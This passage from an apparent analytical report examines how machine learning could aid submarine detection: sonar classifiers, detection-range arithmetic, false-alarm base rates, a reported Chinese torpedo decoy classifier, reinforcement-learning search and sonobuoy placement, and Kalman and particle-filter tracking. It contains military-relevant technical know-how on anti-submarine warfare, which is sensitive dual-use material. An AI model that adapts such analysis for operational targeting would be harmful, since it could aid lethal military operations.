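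Simulation can help separate these effects. A programmer can combine a known source with many sound-speed profiles, depths and distances, then train the network to classify the source the same way each time. How well the classifier works depends on how realistic the simulated ocean is. Reviews that Stefanick discusses suggest that the most successful uses of neural networks in submarine detection combine them with ocean physics and conventional signal processing. He adds that nobody has published a comprehensive analysis of how well the methods withstand changes in noise and sound transmission.

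These problems are smaller for a fixed sensor in home waters, because its owner can record the local background continuously and check the sonar's output against the known movements of its own vessels. Stefanick therefore expects neural networks to help the defenders of a bastion somewhat more than the submarines that enter it.

### Weak signals and detection range

A classifier is useful only if sound from the submarine reaches the sonar, and that sound is usually faint. Stefanick reports that published neural-network detectors still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise. A simplified calculation shows that performance can fall steeply.

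Suppose a detector measures total energy over a fixed listening period, and the operator sets its threshold so that 1% of periods without a target give a false alarm. Suppose also that it detects 99% of targets at 5 kilometres. In a standard model, where the noise follows a bell curve and the signal is much weaker than the noise, halving the signal power halves the distance between the centres of the bell curves for "noise" and "noise plus target".

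| Signal power | Distance | Targets detected | Distance with 6 dB of gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5 km | 99% | 10 km |
| Half | 7 km | 50% | 14 km |
| Quarter | 10 km | 12% | 20 km |
| Eighth | 14 km | 4% | 28 km |

The distances are based on the assumption of spherical spreading, in which sound spreads equally in all directions and nothing absorbs it. Power then falls with the square of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the power. In decibels, the loss grows by 20 × log₁₀(r₂/r₁) as the distance increases from r₁ to r₂.

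The last column shows the increase in detection range that better processing could bring. If new software let the detector perform equally well with a signal 6 decibels weaker, then 20 × log₁₀(r₂/r₁) = 6, where r₁ and r₂ are the old and new ranges. Solving this gives r₂/r₁ = 10^0.3, or about 2. A gain of 6 decibels therefore roughly doubles the range, and a gain of 3 decibels increases it by about 41%.

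How much range a given improvement in decibels adds depends on ocean conditions. In the surface-layer example from Coppens and Sanders in the first section, sound spreads more slowly at long distances but also leaks out of the layer and fades, and 6 decibels would extend the range from about 17 kilometres to 30. A submarine that becomes 6 decibels quieter cancels a 6-decibel improvement in processing. For active sonar, the sound has to travel to the target and back, so the same gain extends the range by only about 41% under spherical spreading when ordinary background noise limits detection.

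Six decibels is a large gain to expect from software. In uniform background noise, an engineer could get the same gain by using four times as many hydrophones at the same spacing. With a simple energy detector, the engineer would have to listen about 16 times as long.

Classification scores cannot be converted into decibels. To measure the gain from a network, engineers would have to run it and the older processor on the same recordings at the same false-alarm rate, weaken the target's sound until each detected, say, half the targets, and take the difference between the two signal levels. The classification results above come from ships close to the hydrophone. Hashemi and colleagues found that, within 2 kilometres, distance added little to predictions of which clips the network would get wrong, and the character of the individual ship mattered far more. Distance would matter a great deal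 at the edge of detection range, where submarine hunters often work.

### When submarines are rare

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if it almost never has a submarine to detect. Consider one that catches 99% of submarines and wrongly reports one in 1% of empty windows, and suppose that one window in 10,000 contains a submarine. In a million windows:

- 100 contain a submarine, and the detector reports 99 of them.
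- 999,900 do not, and the detector reports a submarine in 1% of those, or 9,999.

Of the 10,098 alarms, 99 (about 1%) are correct. The detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 10,000 for half its alarms to be correct.

Accuracy does not show this problem, because a program that never reported a submarine would still be right in 99.99% of windows. In most collections of ship recordings, nearly every clip contains a ship and the categories are roughly similar in size, so a network's accuracy on them gives little idea of how many alarms it would raise in a mostly empty sea.

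A hunter can reduce false alarms by waiting for repeated detections. If errors were independent from one window to the next, two alarms in a row would mean about a 50% chance of a submarine, and three in a row about 99%. But errors often persist. A fishing boat whose machinery sounds like a submarine's will probably sound the same five seconds later, and the network will repeat its mistake. Waiting works well against random fluctuations in the noise, but ruling out vessels that consistently sound like submarines requires better classification, a second type of sensor or a closer look.

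The proportion of windows that contain a submarine also depends on how the hunter uses the detector. If the hunter estimates from intelligence that a particular window has a 10% chance of containing one, the same detector's alarm would be correct about 92% of the time. Machine learning is therefore more useful for checking a contact that the hunter has reason to suspect than for monitoring an ocean where submarines are extremely rare.

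### Submarines are not quiet cargo ships

Merchant ships run large engines near the surface, and their propellers often make clouds of bubbles. A submarine on patrol has quieter machinery and can move slowly and deep enough to avoid most bubble noise, so some of the patterns that help a network tell a tug from a tanker will be faint or absent in a submarine's sound. A network might also learn that low noise means "no vessel", because the public collections label quiet water as background.

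Navies have recordings of their own submarines and of some foreign ones, and could train networks on them. Their results may be better than published results, but outsiders cannot check. Even a navy may have few recordings of a new foreign submarine, especially in wartime conditions, and a refit could change the submarine's sound. Chinese articles have described a highly effective AI system for finding submarines. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, and cited by Asia Times, responded that such a system would presumably need substantial data on the sounds and other signatures of its targets.

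Secrecy also reduces outside help. CIMSEC's *A Roadmap to Successful Sonar AI* points out that navies are almost the only users of passive sonar, so private companies have less reason to invest in machine learning for it than for tasks such as image recognition. The experiments with speech models and everyday audio suggest that advances in general audio models may carry over, but someone still has to adapt the models and test them on submarine recordings.

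### The 92.2% decoy study

Neural networks can also classify the echoes in active sonar. The sonar may receive plenty of sound, but much of it comes from rocks, wrecks, fish and the seabed, and the network has to find the echoes that resemble a submarine's. Decoys make this harder by imitating a submarine's echoes.

In 2025, news outlets reported that a Chinese system could distinguish submarines from decoys with 92.2% accuracy. Asianet Newsable, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, attributes the work to researchers from the Chinese navy's armament department and the China State Shipbuilding Corporation, led by Wu Yajun and Liu Liwen. The Chinese-language journal *Command Control & Simulation* published their work that April.

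The researchers designed the system for fast torpedoes, which must distinguish a real submarine from decoys without an operator's help. They first simulated how submarines and decoys disturb the water, using classified data from torpedo test ranges. They then enlarged the dataset with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces imitation signals and the other is trained to detect flaws in them. Finally, they trained a convolutional network on the resulting spectral images to classify the signals.

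Against the most advanced false signals, the recognition rate rose from 61.3% to more than 80%. The highest result was 92.2%, in what Asianet Newsable calls real-time torpedo conditions. Its report mentions no test against a submarine at sea.

The improvement over the starting figure is substantial, but training on generated signals carries the same risk as dividing ship clips at random. If the same generator produced the training and test signals, the network might have learned patterns specific to that generator, and a foreign decoy's signals could be quite different. The reliability of the system's labels also depends on the proportion of decoys among the targets. If a torpedo met nine decoys for every submarine, and the system correctly identified 92.2% of each type, only about 57% of the contacts it labelled as submarines would be real.

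More importantly, this torpedo is fired after somebody has already found a submarine. It picks up a few strong contacts at short range, where a submarine is quite likely to be present. The result is relevant to whether a submarine under attack can escape, but it is almost no evidence of how far away a sonar could detect one or how many false alarms it would produce during a search.

### Why Sanchez calls the gain evolutionary

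*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026), a survey of technologies that might expose SSBNs, is the most direct recent assessment of these methods. Sanchez finds that, of these technologies, only AI processing of passive sonar can improve detection, and he considers the advance evolutionary. *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, his abstract for an MIT seminar, explains the reasoning in more detail.

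Sanchez makes order-of-magnitude estimates for each technology to judge whether it addresses a current limit on detection and whether it could plausibly perform well enough. He finds that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the current limits. If ocean noise already drowns out the submarine, for instance, a more sensitive hydrophone will only record the noise more precisely. Space-based sensors and lasers would need advances far beyond what appears plausible in the foreseeable future. Software that extracts more information from noisy recordings does address a current limit, so Sanchez considers it the most promising approach. He bases the word "evolutionary" on what the relevant algorithms have achieved in the unclassified literature.

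Detection theory also gives a reason to expect limited gains. In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, if the statistics of the signal and noise are known exactly, the best test compares how probable the data would be with and without a target. No other test of the same data, including a neural network, can have a higher detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. When the noise is too complicated for engineers to describe, a network can help by learning an approximation to the best test from examples. The most it can gain is the difference in performance between the existing processor and the best test, which may be large in a strait crowded with ships and small in open water with steady noise.

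The main weakness in Sanchez's argument is that it relies on unclassified research, and a navy with large arrays and years of submarine recordings could have better methods. But a secret breakthrough would have to be very large to change the scale of the search. Under spherical spreading, extending a detection range from 5 kilometres to 50 takes a 20-decibel improvement, equivalent to using 100 times as many hydrophones. A 3-decibel improvement would extend the range to 7 kilometres, which would be valuable to an escort protecting a convoy, but a navy hunting submarines in a bastion would still have millions of square kilometres to search.

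## How does reinforcement learning decide where to search?

In published simulations, search policies trained by reinforcement learning have beaten fixed search patterns and weaker learning programs. There is much less evidence that they beat good classical planners. In a direct comparison from a NATO-funded 2025 study, the learned policy did about as well as an analytical method that needed no training.

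### Search as a decision problem

A hunter has to choose each move without knowing where the submarine is. Mathematicians call such problems partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The table lists the parts of the problem for two kinds of hunter.

| Part | Vehicle towing a passive array | Aircraft laying sonobuoys |
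|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | The source's position, course and speed | The same, plus how noise varies across the area |
| Observation | A bearing to a sound, or silence | Readings from each buoy already in the water |
| Belief | A map of where the source probably is | An estimated position and its uncertainty |
| Action | A change of heading | Where to drop the next buoy |
| Reward | Points for detections or a good listening position | Points while the position estimate is precise enough |

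The policy selects each action based on the belief, which serves the same purpose as the probability map in classical search planning. The belief combines all past observations, including those that detected nothing, into one current estimate, so the policy doesn't need the full history.

The best policy earns the most reward on average over a whole search. Designers usually add up the rewards as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a detection 100 steps from now is worth 37% as much as one now, so the policy favours quick searches.

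An equation for the best policy exists. Loisy and Eloy (2021), in *Searching for a source without gradients*, give it for a robot looking for the source of a smell in turbulent air. That problem has much the same structure, because the source is hidden and the robot picks up only occasional traces. Let v(b) be the expected number of steps still needed when the belief is b and every later move is the best one. Then:

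v(b) = minₐ Σ P(b′ | b, a) × [1 + v(b′)]

For each action a, the planner lists every belief b′ that could follow. It adds the step just used to the remaining search time from each b′, weights the result by the probability of b′, and sums over all b′. The best action has the smallest total.

Calculating v exactly is difficult because there are so many possible beliefs. Even on a 10-by-10 grid, with four possible moves and three possible observations at each step, a 100-step search can unfold in 12¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10¹⁰⁸, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Practical planners therefore approximate v or replace it with something easier to calculate.

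### Rewarding information

A common replacement is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A cell that is equally likely to contain a target or not has an entropy of 1, and a cell whose contents are certain has an entropy of 0. Ristic and Skvortsov (2019), in *Intermittent Information-Driven Search for Underwater Targets*, used entropy to steer a simulated drone that lands on the sea, listens, and flies on to another spot. Their "threat map" gives each of C cells its own probability Pₘ of containing a target. The entropy of the map is the average over the cells:

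H = −(1/C) Σ [Pₘ log₂ Pₘ + (1 − Pₘ) log₂(1 − Pₘ)]

The reward for an action α is the expected fall in entropy:

R(α) = H(before) − E[H(after α)]

E stands for the expected value. The program averages over the possible sonar readings because it has to choose an action before the reading arrives.

For example, suppose a map has two cells, with a 50% and a 20% probability of containing a target, and the searcher can look in one of them. A look has an 80% chance of detecting a target if one is there and a 10% chance of giving a false alarm if the cell is empty. In the first cell, the chance of a detection, true or false, is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 45%. A detection would raise the cell's probability to 0.4/0.45, or 89%, and no detection would lower it to 0.1/0.55, or 18%. The entropies after these two results are 0.50 and 0.68 bits, with a weighted average of 0.60. The cell's entropy started at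 1 bit, so the expected fall is 0.40. Averaging over both cells halves this, giving a reward of 0.20.

| | Look in cell 1 | Look in cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 50% | 20% |
| Entropy of the cell before | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Chance of a detection | 45% | 24% |
| Probability after a detection | 89% | 67% |
| Probability after silence | 18% | 5% |
| Expected entropy of the cell after | 0.60 | 0.45 |
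| Reward | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The program therefore looks in cell 1. It would make the same choice if the probability in cell 2 were 90%, because a look in cell 2 would earn a reward of only 0.07, even though it would be much more likely to detect a target. The entropy reward favours reducing uncertainty, which is slightly different from finding a target. Ristic and Skvortsov partly correct for this by adding a rule that once the probability in any cell passes 70%, the drone moves towards that cell across the water instead of flying away.

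Their map also treats the cells as independent, so both cells in the example could contain a target. Every cell starts at 50%, so the map of 10,000 cells initially implies about 5,000 targets. Independence may suit a search for an unknown number of objects, but it wastes information in a search for one submarine, because finding one cell empty should raise the probability of all the others.

In 1,000 simulated searches for a single stationary target, the drone found it 997 times within the time limit. A version that relied on information gain alone, without the long flights, eventually got stuck when every available move had the same expected gain. Ristic and Skvortsov did not compare their method with searching in parallel lanes. Their simulated sea is also very simple. The chance of detection falls smoothly with distance, and each detection gives the target's distance as well as its direction,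 unlike most passive sonar.

### Planning one step ahead or many

Ristic and Skvortsov's search program calculates each move from a known model of the sensor and looks only one reading ahead. They call autonomous search a form of reinforcement learning, but their program does not improve with practice. Reinforcement learning usually means training a policy over many complete searches, so that a move can be credited for what it makes possible later.

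Suppose a vehicle has three steps left and a perfect sensor. The cell next to it has a 20% chance of containing the source. Two cells farther away, next to each other, have a 25% chance each, and reaching them uses one step without any searching. A planner that looks only one step ahead searches the nearby cell first, because travelling gains nothing immediately. It then has time to travel and search only one distant cell, for a total chance of 45%. Travelling first leaves time to search both distant cells, for a total of 50%. A program that tried both orders over many simulated searches would receive more reward on average for travelling first, and its policy would shift toward that order.

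In larger problems, the advantage of planning ahead can be small. Loisy and Eloy tested the one-step entropy method, known as infotaxis, on their smell problem. It failed in fewer than 0.1% of searches under almost all conditions. Simpler rules, such as always maximising the chance of finding the source on the next move, typically failed in more than 1% and sometimes in more than 10%. In two dimensions, planning several steps ahead shortened the average search by 3–11%, although in one case looking five steps ahead made it longer. Deep reinforcement learning, which stores the policy in a neural network, found optimal or near-optimal strategies, but its lead over infotaxis shrank as the number of dimensions grew.

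Loisy and Heinonen (2023) then compared deep reinforcement learning with standard programs for solving POMDPs approximately in *Deep reinforcement learning for the olfactory search POMDP*. They found it competitive, particularly for producing compact policies that a robot can run. In both studies the source stays still, and in the first the searcher knows exactly how its observations arise. A submarine can move, and its hunter lacks that exact knowledge. Still, these results make infotaxis a sensible minimum standard for a learned search planner, though most of the underwater studies do not apply it.

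### How practice changes a policy

Several of the underwater studies use a training method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI developed. It uses two neural networks. The policy gives each possible action a probability, and the critic estimates how much reward the rest of the search will bring.

The computer runs a batch of simulated searches, choosing actions at random according to the policy's probabilities. It then compares the reward that followed each action with the critic's estimate. If the reward was higher, the computer adjusts the policy to make that action more likely in similar situations, and if the reward was lower, less likely. Large adjustments can suddenly ruin a working policy, so PPO removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion in one round, often 20%.

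Nearly all the computation happens during training, before a vehicle enters the water. The policy network in the NATO-funded study has fewer than 5,000 adjustable numbers, so choosing a heading takes almost no computing power. An analytical planner may have to repeat a long calculation at every step, and the calculation becomes harder with more vehicles and targets. Needing less computation at sea is the most practical reason to train a policy, even one that only matches the analytical plan.

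### Early experiments with simulated sound

In *Deep reinforcement learning for cognitive sonar*, Summers, Trader and colleagues (2018) described an early attempt to apply reinforcement learning to active sonar. They reasoned that recordings of real hunts with known outcomes are scarce, and that the experts in them may not have made the best choices. They therefore planned to start from expert behaviour and improve on it by having the system compete against itself, as programs for the board game Go had done. Their simulator used computational models of underwater sound. They published only a conference abstract, which included no numerical results or comparison with another planner, so there is no evidence in it of how well the method worked.

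*Exploring the use of AI in marine acoustic sensor management* (Clark, Hunter and colleagues, 2022) gives results for a "toy problem" in which a single underwater vehicle searches an area 25 kilometres across for a stationary source. The source emits a 20-hertz tone, similar to the call of a large whale. At each step the vehicle moves a fixed distance in one of several directions and loses a point if it detects nothing. A 100-step search therefore scores −100 if the vehicle never detects the source and 0 if it detects it at every step. The vehicle is also penalised for approaching the edge of the area.

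Clark and colleagues calculated the sound level at each position with an established propagation model, which accounts for how sound bends at different depths and reflects off the seabed. The detection zones form rings around the source, so a vehicle moving closer can lose the sound and then regain it. This is much more realistic than a detection probability that falls steadily with distance, although the simulation has a flat seabed, constant background noise and a detector that never gives a false alarm.

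Researchers first trained a policy whose only input was the vehicle's own position. When the source stayed in the same place in every search, the policy learned to steer the vehicle there. When the source moved between searches, the policy failed, and one vehicle that started near a source continued towards a corner of the area. The researchers then trained a policy that received the vehicle's recent moves and the signal strength at each one. Across 300 test searches, this policy scored about 20 points higher than the position-only policy.

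The baseline in that comparison is weak, because a policy without sonar readings cannot tell where a moving source has gone. Clark and colleagues did not test a classical planner, or even a simple rule such as turning back when the signal weakens.

The source was also very loud. Its level was 190 decibels, against 90 decibels of noise and a 10-decibel detection threshold, so the sound could lose 90 decibels on its way to the vehicle and still be detected. Sound from a submarine with the 120-decibel source level in the earlier sonar-equation example could lose only 20 decibels, which would give a detection range of 10 metres if it spread equally in all directions. A real submarine's level at 20 hertz could be quite different, and a towed array would remove some of the noise, but the experiment provides little evidence about searches for quiet targets.

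### Placing sonobuoys

An aircraft laying sonobuoys has a limited supply and must decide where to drop each one. It can follow a fixed grid or use readings from the first buoys to place the rest. *Using hybrid multiobjective machine learning to optimise sonobuoy placement patterns* (Taylor, Maskell and Ralph, 2023) studied the trade-off between laying a field quickly and locating the target precisely. Before the mission, an evolutionary algorithm generates many patterns, keeps the best and varies them. During the mission, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chosen pattern as new information arrives. The evolved patterns were significantly better than standard grids, and reinforcement learning improved them further.

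An earlier presentation of the work, *Optimizing Sonobuoy Placement using Multiobjective Machine Learning* (2022), explains that the model used spherical spreading for simplicity. The model therefore left out the layers and reflections that often determine where a buoy can detect anything.

*Joint optimization of sonar waveform selection and sonobuoy placement* (Taylor, Maskell and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up for active sonar that optimizes the choice of sound pulse together with the placement of the buoys. A constant-frequency pulse is better for measuring how fast a target is approaching or receding, while a pulse that sweeps through a range of frequencies is better for measuring its distance. A fixed transmitter at the edge of the area sends the pulses, and the buoys receive the echoes.

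The researchers first looked for the best fixed plan. They tested patterns of 8 to 20 buoys on 30 maps of background noise, trying every mix of the two pulse types in a repeating series of six. The best results came from 14 or 15 buoys, with sweeping pulses making up about 60–80% of the series. More buoys did not always help, because the aircraft needed longer to lay them and the target could leave the area first.

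They then trained a PPO policy to choose among 5,000 possible drop points and between the two pulses. In 100 new random environments, the best learned policy kept the estimated position within a set distance of the true one for more of the time than the best fixed plan did, at every distance they tried up to a kilometre. The policy performed best after 8 million training steps and worse after 20 million, probably because it had begun to fit peculiarities of the training runs.

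This comparison is stronger than the one in the whale-call experiment because the researchers worked to find a good fixed plan. But a fixed plan cannot respond to readings, so the test does not separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of reacting. Planners that react without learning already exist. *Non-myopic sensor scheduling for multistatic sonobuoy fields* (Angley, Ristic and colleagues, 2017) presents one that plans more than one step ahead when choosing which buoy should transmit and which pulse it should send. For passive sensors, *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* aims to optimise positions directly from the sonar equation. A test against planners like these would better measure what learning adds.

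The simulation also leaves out most of the search. Every buoy detects the single target, although distant buoys provide little useful information. There are no false alarms, and the buoys do not drift. The result therefore concerns how precisely a field of buoys can locate a submarine it has already detected.

### Coordinating vehicles over a slow link

Underwater vehicles that search as a network use sound to share what they find. NATO's Centre for Maritime Research and Experimentation (CMRE) works on how vehicles in such networks cooperate. CMRE's *Emerging and Disruptive Technologies for Autonomous Anti-Submarine Warfare* describes this work as one of three parts of a wider anti-submarine warfare programme.

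*Optimizing Source Localization via Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Underwater Networks* (Middelkoop, Celi and colleagues, 2025), a NATO-funded study, tested a learned policy for two vehicles. Each vehicle tows a passive array that gives a bearing but cannot distinguish left from right. The acoustic modem can send at most one 60-byte message a second, and many messages are lost.

That capacity limits what the vehicles can share. A sonar contact consists of a bearing and the sensor's two coordinates. At four bytes per number, five contacts fit in one message. A probability map of 10,000 cells, at one byte per cell, would need 167 messages and take nearly three minutes to send even if none were lost. The vehicles therefore exchange contacts, and each builds its own map from them.

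The reward has two main parts. One is the average probability that the two sensors will detect the source from their current positions. The other depends on the angle between their lines of sight to the source. Two bearings locate a source best when they cross at right angles. At fixed distances, this part of the reward is proportional to the square of the sine of the angle, so at 30 degrees it is a quarter of its value at 90 degrees. It is zero when both vehicles are in line with the source. The reward also falls by one point whenever a vehicle is out of detection range.

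Middelkoop and colleagues trained the policy in a fast, simplified simulator that supplied the true position of the source. They then tested it in a slower simulator with more detailed models of the vehicles, sensors and communications, where the vehicles had to estimate the source's position from bearings. The source was stationary, and the vehicles started 1.5 kilometres away. For comparison, they ran an existing analytical method, designed for the same task, for an hour from each of the same eight pairs of starting points.

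The learned policy's average error was 87.4 metres, compared with 81.9 for the analytical method, although the paper describes the learned policy as slightly better on average. The learned policy's results also varied more, with a standard deviation of 54 metres compared with 38. Over eight runs, a difference of 5.5 metres in average error is too small to show which method is better. The vehicles using the learned policy behaved sensibly, approaching the source and circling it roughly a quarter-turn apart.

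In a second experiment, the researchers deliberately dropped messages between the two vehicles. When a message failed to arrive, the vehicle assumed its partner had kept its last known course. The pair still found and circled the source when only 40% of messages arrived, although their paths became less steady. At 20% they no longer coordinated. The vehicles had been trained with perfect communication, so their tolerance for lost messages came largely from the simple hand-written rule for filling in missing positions.

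Middelkoop and colleagues suggest that the successful move between simulators may be partly due to their simplifying assumptions. They expect reinforcement learning to outperform analytical planners with larger fleets and several moving sources, because the analytical planners would be hard to run in real time. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it.

Newer work concentrates on the limits of communication. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Sensing and Covert Transmissions for Collaborative Multi-AUV Systems*, point out that earlier studies of cooperative learning often assume ideal communication. Real messages are slow and unreliable, and an opponent may detect them. Their framework trains vehicles to consider how useful a piece of information is to the shared task. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A novel underwater target tracking method in UASNs*,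 use reinforcement learning in fixed networks to choose which sensors to use while saving energy.

### Weak opponents in the tests

Some reported gains are large mainly because the comparison program was poor. In *Probabilistic perception-based TS-DQN decision-making for autonomous USV submarine search*, a Chinese study, an uncrewed surface vessel looks for a submarine entering an important sea area. The new learning method succeeded in 38.85% of simulated searches, which the study describes as 18 times better than the runner-up, so the runner-up succeeded only about 2% of the time. The runner-up was another reinforcement learning program, not a simple pattern such as sweeping the area in lanes, which might have done better than either. Sonar detection in the simulation depends only on distance and angle.

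*Task-Semantic Graph-Driven Distributed Agent Networking for Underwater Target Tracking* (2026) likewise compares its method for teams of vehicles with other learning methods, and leaves more realistic acoustic channels and field tests to future work. Such comparisons help researchers choose a learning algorithm, but a navy deciding whether to replace its existing search planner would need to compare that planner with the learned one, giving both the same sensors, prior map and amount of time.

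### Realistic sound or more practice

Training needs many simulated steps, and detailed simulators are slow. To speed this up, Gallici, Masmitja and Martín (2025), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Underwater Acoustic Tracking via Autonomous Vehicles*, built a simplified version of a detailed vehicle simulator and ran many copies of it at once on a graphics processor. With one vehicle and one target, the detailed simulator ran 2.7 steps a second and the fast one ran more than 80,000. They trained their first policy for 10 billion steps in a day and a half, which would have taken more than a century at 2.7 steps a second.

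The vehicles in this work follow targets that send out signals for measuring distance, so the task differs from searching for a quiet submarine. But the results illustrate a general risk of training in a simplified simulator. With three vehicles following one very fast target, the policy caused no collisions in the fast simulator but had a 15% collision rate in the detailed one. This is probably because the fast simulator checked for collisions only every 30 seconds, so training did not teach the policy to avoid collisions between checks.

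Simplified sound could cause similar errors. The table compares how much practice four of the policies had and how their training simulators represented sound.

| Study | Training steps | Sound in the training simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | At most 150,000 before scores levelled off | Calculated losses in a layered ocean |
| Middelkoop and colleagues | 3 million | Detection probability set by the sensor's position relative to the source |
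| Taylor and colleagues (active sonar) | 8 million for the best policy | Noise varies by place, and every buoy detects the target |
| Gallici and colleagues | 10 billion | Noisy distance measurements within 450 metres |

In the study with the most realistic simulation of sound, the agent had by far the least training. Clark and colleagues found that the slowest part of their program was calculating the reward, which requires an acoustic simulation.

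The choice of sound model affects where a policy places its sensors. In the earlier example from Coppens and Sanders, a surface layer that trapped sound gave a detection range of about 17 kilometres. With spherical spreading and no absorption, the range would be about 8 kilometres. A policy trained on the simpler model would place sonobuoys much too close together in that layer and run out after covering a fraction of the area. In other conditions it could leave gaps, because sound bending away from a buoy may not reach it even from nearby.

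Engineers could calculate sound losses in advance and store them, so the training program only has to look them up. They would need to calculate them for many depths, seasons and seabeds, because a policy trained on one set of conditions may fail under another. The stored values would be only as accurate as the ocean measurements behind them.

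## Can learned systems keep hold of a submarine once it is found?

A submarine's detected position starts to go out of date immediately, so tracking it requires a steady stream of new detections. Learned policies have steered real vehicles to follow an underwater target for hours, but the target was a drone whose acoustic signals gave its distance. Other studies used simulations that leave out much of what makes a quiet submarine hard to follow.

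### Predict, compare, update

A tracking program repeatedly predicts where the submarine should be, compares the prediction with a new contact, and updates its estimate. The best-known method is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

Suppose the submarine is travelling along a line. The last estimate put it at kilometre 0, with a typical error of 1 kilometre, and its speed at 10 kilometres per hour, with a typical error of 2. Half an hour later, the filter predicts it is at kilometre 5. The uncertainty in its speed adds another kilometre of error. The squares of independent errors add, so the prediction has a typical error of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 kilometres.

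A new contact then puts the submarine at kilometre 7, with a sonar error of 1 kilometre. The filter moves its estimate part of the way towards the contact:

new estimate = prediction + K × (contact − prediction), where K = P/(P + R)

P, the squared error of the prediction, is 2 here, and R, the squared error of the contact, is 1. K is therefore 2/3, and the new estimate is 5 + 2/3 × 2, or kilometre 6.3. Its typical error is 0.8 kilometres, smaller than the error of either the prediction or the contact.

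The Kalman filter gives the best estimate when errors follow bell curves and the sensor measures position fairly directly. Passive sonar often fails the second condition, because a single bearing narrows the target's position only to a long, thin wedge. Many trackers therefore use a particle filter, which represents the estimate as a set of guesses, called particles, each with a position and a velocity. In *Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Selection in Maritime Surveillance*, Starodubov, Prabowo and colleagues (2026) use 500 particles to track a boat in a simulated marina. The program moves every particle forward, then gives more weight to those that fit the new reading. If a sensor detects nothing, the particles inside its field of view lose weight, just as a failed look lowers a cell's probability in Bayesian search. When a few particles hold most of the weight, the program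 copies them and discards the weakest.

Between contacts, the area that could contain the submarine grows with the square of the time elapsed. After three hours at 10 kilometres per hour in an unknown direction, that area is 2,800 square kilometres, the figure given in the first section. If the tracker knew the submarine's course to within 10 degrees either way and its speed to within 1 kilometre per hour, the area would be only about 63 square kilometres. But this smaller area applies only if the submarine has not turned. To allow for turns, the tracker has to search a much larger area, and if it doesn't, it will look in the wrong place after a turn.

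### Which contact belongs to which track?

The program also has to decide whether a new contact came from the submarine it is following. It usually starts by rejecting contacts too far from the prediction. In the Kalman example, the typical combined error of the prediction and the sonar is √(2 + 1), or about 1.7 kilometres. The contact at kilometre 7 is 2 kilometres from the prediction, which is normal. A contact at kilometre 12 would be 7 kilometres away, about four times the typical error, so the program would probably reject it.

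Several contacts may pass this test. With two tracks and three new contacts, there are 13 ways to match them if each track can take at most one contact and leftover contacts count as false alarms. After ten such rounds, there are about 138 billion possible histories. Practical trackers keep only the more likely histories or average over them, and a misleading early contact can lead them to discard the correct one.

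False alarms make this much worse. Suppose sensors produce one false contact per 1,000 square kilometres each time they look. A simple tracker links each contact to any contact in the next look that a submarine could have reached at up to 10 kilometres per hour. If the looks are half an hour apart, the submarine could be anywhere in a circle of 79 square kilometres, which contains an average of 0.08 false contacts. If they are two hours apart, the circle covers 1,257 square kilometres and contains an average of 1.26.

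| Look | False chains, looks every half hour | False chains, looks every two hours |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 |
| Second | 8 | 126 |
| Third | 0.6 | 158 |
| Fourth | Under 0.1 | 199 |

The sensors produce the same number of false contacts per look in both columns. Chains die out when the circle contains fewer than one false contact on average, and multiply when it contains more. Real trackers also check for a steady course and a consistent sound, which raises the limit but does not remove it. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that even a tracker with unlimited computing power can fail once false contacts pass a certain density, which varies with the sensors, the sea and the target.

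A false contact can also end a correct track. If it lies closer to the predicted position than the real contact does, the program may follow it and look in the wrong place next time. Stefanick lists three things that make a single target harder to track, none of which a tracking algorithm controls: a lower chance of detection, more false alarms and a faster target.

A learned classifier could help by rejecting false contacts before tracking begins. If it removed nine out of ten in the example, the two-hour figure would fall from 1.26 to 0.13 and the false chains would die out. But if it also rejected half the real contacts, the average gap between them would double and the area to search after each gap would roughly quadruple.

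### Tracking before deciding

The methods so far detect first and track afterwards. Each sensor reports a contact only when a signal crosses a threshold. This greatly reduces communication but discards signals just below the threshold.

The alternative, called track-before-detect, adds up the raw signal along each path the submarine might have taken and only then decides whether anything is there. Suppose a submarine raises the sensor's reading by as much as the noise typically varies, and the alarm is set at three times that variation. A single look detects the submarine only 2.3% of the time. Over 16 looks along the correct path, the signal grows 16-fold, while the random noise partly cancels and grows only fourfold. An alarm set at three times the variation in the summed noise now detects the submarine 84% of the time. But the program has to test a huge number of paths, so it needs a stricter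 setting to control false alarms. At four times the variation, it would still detect the submarine half the time.

This works best when the program can combine raw data from several sensors, which is difficult under water. A towed array with 32 hydrophones, each taking 2,000 two-byte samples a second, produces 128,000 bytes a second. The acoustic modem in the NATO-funded study would need about 36 minutes to send one second of that sound, whereas a contact report fits in a single message. A vehicle could instead send one byte for the sound energy in each of 100 frequency bands in each of 72 directions, but that would still take two minutes per snapshot.

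Seabed arrays connected to shore by cable avoid this bottleneck. Track-before-detect is therefore easier for a navy defending its own waters than for a group of UUVs far from home. An attacker can disrupt the method by cutting or jamming the links.

### One listener with no distance

A single passive listener also has to manoeuvre to work out the target's distance. Suppose submarine A starts 5 kilometres east of a stationary listener and moves north at 5 kilometres per hour, while submarine B starts 10 kilometres east and moves north at 10 kilometres per hour. B is always twice as far away as A in the same direction, so the listener gets identical bearings from both while it stays still.

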